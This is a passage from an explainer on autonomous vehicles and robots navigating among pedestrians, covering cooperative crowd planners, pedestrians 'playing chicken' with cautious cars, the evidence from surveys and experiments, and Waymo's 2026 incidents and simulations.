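After the correction, the best cooperative planner was unsafe about half as often as the one that ignored cooperation, rather than a third as often. Some of the densest groups contain only two or three of its runs, so this figure is rough. Assuming that people wouldn't cooperate was therefore less safe as well as less efficient. Trautman and colleagues explain that when the robot planned as if people couldn't see it, it tried to creep along the walls but couldn't steer precisely enough.

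They also tested a simple planner that drove straight ahead and slowed or stopped for anyone in its way. It was never unsafe, but it stopped making progress above 0.55 people per square metre. People operating the robot by remote control were also always safe and got through denser crowds, so there were paths through those crowds.

Cooperation depends on people noticing the robot. Cafeteria customers barely noticed its first version, a camera and a laptop on a low base, particularly in crowds. The team gave it a body the size of a human torso, a tablet for a face and a sun hat, and people responded well. Relying on others to make room is risky when they may be looking at a phone. That risk is small at the robot's walking pace or below, but a car would be safer starting with a manoeuvre that invites cooperation and can still be abandoned, as in the left turn where the car edges forward and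 checks whether the other driver yields.

### If everybody expects the car to stop

People who know that a vehicle will always make room for them have less reason to make room for it. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) analyses crossing the street as a game of Chicken, like the earlier example of two drivers at a single-lane bridge. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, Millard-Ball explains that pedestrians today usually give way even where they have priority, because they have far more to lose than the driver and because the driver might be drunk or distracted.

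The break-even rule also applies to the pedestrian's choice. If waiting takes 10 seconds and being hit is as bad as a million seconds of delay, stepping out is worthwhile only if the chance that the car fails to stop is below one in 100,000. Few pedestrians would trust an unknown driver to be that reliable, but they might trust an automated car that has stopped every time they have seen it, provided it has enough room to brake.

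Millard-Ball expects this to slow automated cars in busy city centres, where people would cross wherever they liked. City planners could respond with fences and stricter jaywalking enforcement, or accept the change and give more streets to pedestrians. The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell* notes that Millard-Ball's analysis depends on pedestrians being able to tell which cars drive themselves. While they can't, they may keep waiting until they are sure a car has seen them.

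The delay c would then no longer be fixed. Suppose a car passes 40 people standing at the kerb on each trip and loses 5 seconds whenever one steps out. It loses 10 seconds a trip if 5 percent of them step out, and 100 seconds if the habit spreads to half of them. The operator also couldn't easily make the car guard less, because it would meet ten times as many people stepping out as before, many of them relying on it to stop. Recordings from before the habit spread would no longer be a sound basis for setting δ, for the reasons given in the section on calibration.

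#### Do people take advantage?

The evidence is mixed, but surveys mostly support Millard-Ball. *Wait or cross?* (2026) describes an Australian questionnaire in which 493 people reported a stronger intention to cross in risky situations in front of automated vehicles than in front of human drivers, and saw less risk in doing so. But questionnaire answers may not match what people do at a kerb.

Street studies give mixed evidence on whether pedestrians treat automated vehicles differently. *Human-Centered Design for Connected Automation* (2025) cites one study that found no discernible difference from ordinary vehicles. In another, people who met a seemingly driverless car mostly stepped out in front of it without hesitation, but were more careful if it drove aggressively. The second result suggests that people respond to how a vehicle behaves as well as to whether it seems driverless.

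In *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions*, Pu, Xie and colleagues (2026) used near-collisions recorded in six US cities to train one model of how pedestrians avoid automated vehicles and another of how they avoid ordinary ones. In simulated encounters, pedestrians yielded more often to automated vehicles than to ordinary ones, rather than exploiting the automated vehicles' caution. They also reacted faster and crossed more slowly around automated vehicles, and conflicts were less common.

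This is evidence against the idea that people are already bolder around automated vehicles, but weaker evidence about what they will learn. The only automated vehicle in the recordings was the one collecting the data, with its sensors in full view, and many pedestrians had probably never met one before. People who are unsure what a vehicle will do have good reason to hang back. Selecting near-collisions also tends to leave out the encounters that matter most here, in which a person steps out early, the car slows smoothly and nothing alarming happens.

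#### A car that sometimes holds its course

In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) tested a way to discourage pedestrians from exploiting a car's caution. Their vehicle follows a model called Sequential Chicken, in which the car and the pedestrian repeatedly choose to go fast or slow as they approach each other. Each becomes more likely to yield as the distance shrinks, but there is always some probability that the car won't yield.

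In a single round, even a small probability that the car will hold its course can be enough to deter a pedestrian from pushing ahead. If yielding delays the pedestrian by 1 second and a collision is as bad as U seconds of delay, pushing ahead gains nothing on average once that probability reaches 1/U. This threshold is 1 percent for U = 100, the value Soni and Fox gave the vehicle, and one in a million for U = 1,000,000.

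Soni and Fox asked 27 people to cross in front of a real one-seat vehicle 20 times each. For safety, the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, the participants had to take tiny steps, and a passenger could cut the power. The model matched the way people yielded more as they got closer, but only if a conflict was as bad for them as losing about 3 seconds. Soni and Fox suggest that people were avoiding uncomfortable closeness as much as a collision, and that they trusted the passenger to stop the vehicle.

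The passenger made three emergency stops in 540 crossings. The three participants involved said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing the passenger and would have been less aggressive without that protection. Three incidents are few, but they are the most direct evidence here that a guaranteed stop encourages people to push ahead.

Pedestrians won 57 percent of the contested situations. That figure is a poor guide to who would win on a street, because the experimenter moved the vehicle's starting point closer after each pedestrian win and further away after each loss, which pushes the result towards an even split. The study also had no group facing a vehicle that always yielded, so it didn't measure how much exploitation the strategy prevents.

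Deliberately keeping a chance of collision would also break the fifth rule of RSS, which requires a car to avoid any accident it safely can, and no careful driver would do it. Soni and Fox suggest that a vehicle might discourage people just as well by merely coming uncomfortably close, but more often. On a road, that could mean slowing late but still in time to stop. This would reduce comfort and the safety margin, and the car would depend more on its brakes and its estimate of where the person is going.

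### Robotaxis in 2026

By August 2026, Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was operating in 15 US cities. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that its cars kept running into situations they weren't prepared for. Growth alone would produce such encounters, because a larger fleet meets rare situations more often. A situation that arises once in 100,000 trips would occur about every three months in a fleet that makes 1,000 trips a day, but daily in one that makes 100,000. Every car with the same software is likely to handle it in the same way.

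Some of these situations have little to do with the size of a safety margin. *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* (Woodard, November 2026) describes a video from San Francisco in which a Waymo car tried to get around police cars that were carrying out a traffic break, a manoeuvre that slows or holds back the traffic behind them. An assertive car should usually go around slow vehicles, since otherwise it would queue behind every delivery van. If the car took the police for ordinary slow traffic, a larger following distance would not have made it stay behind them. The error would then resemble that of the robot whose map left out the spilled coffee.

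Perez (2026), in *What experts say about LA’s autonomous cars and their safety record*, reports that Waymo's safety record is improving, with caveats. But a collision record combines the effects of better sensors, faster reactions, easier routes and greater caution. It also omits how long a hesitant car delays the people behind it, so it can't show whether a particular cautious action was worth the delay.

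Simulation can separate these effects, because a developer can run the same encounter with a bolder car and a more cautious one. *Waymo made a virtual human driver to improve its robotaxis* (Dent, 2026) describes ReD, a simulated driver that Waymo built to help its cars avoid accidents. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had warned in 2017 that a simulator can reproduce the accident rate of one way of driving almost perfectly and still mispredict the rate for another, if the new way includes an unusual move that confuses people and that nobody modelled. A simulated human who behaves realistically around today's cars may therefore be a poor guide to how people would treat a car that yields less.
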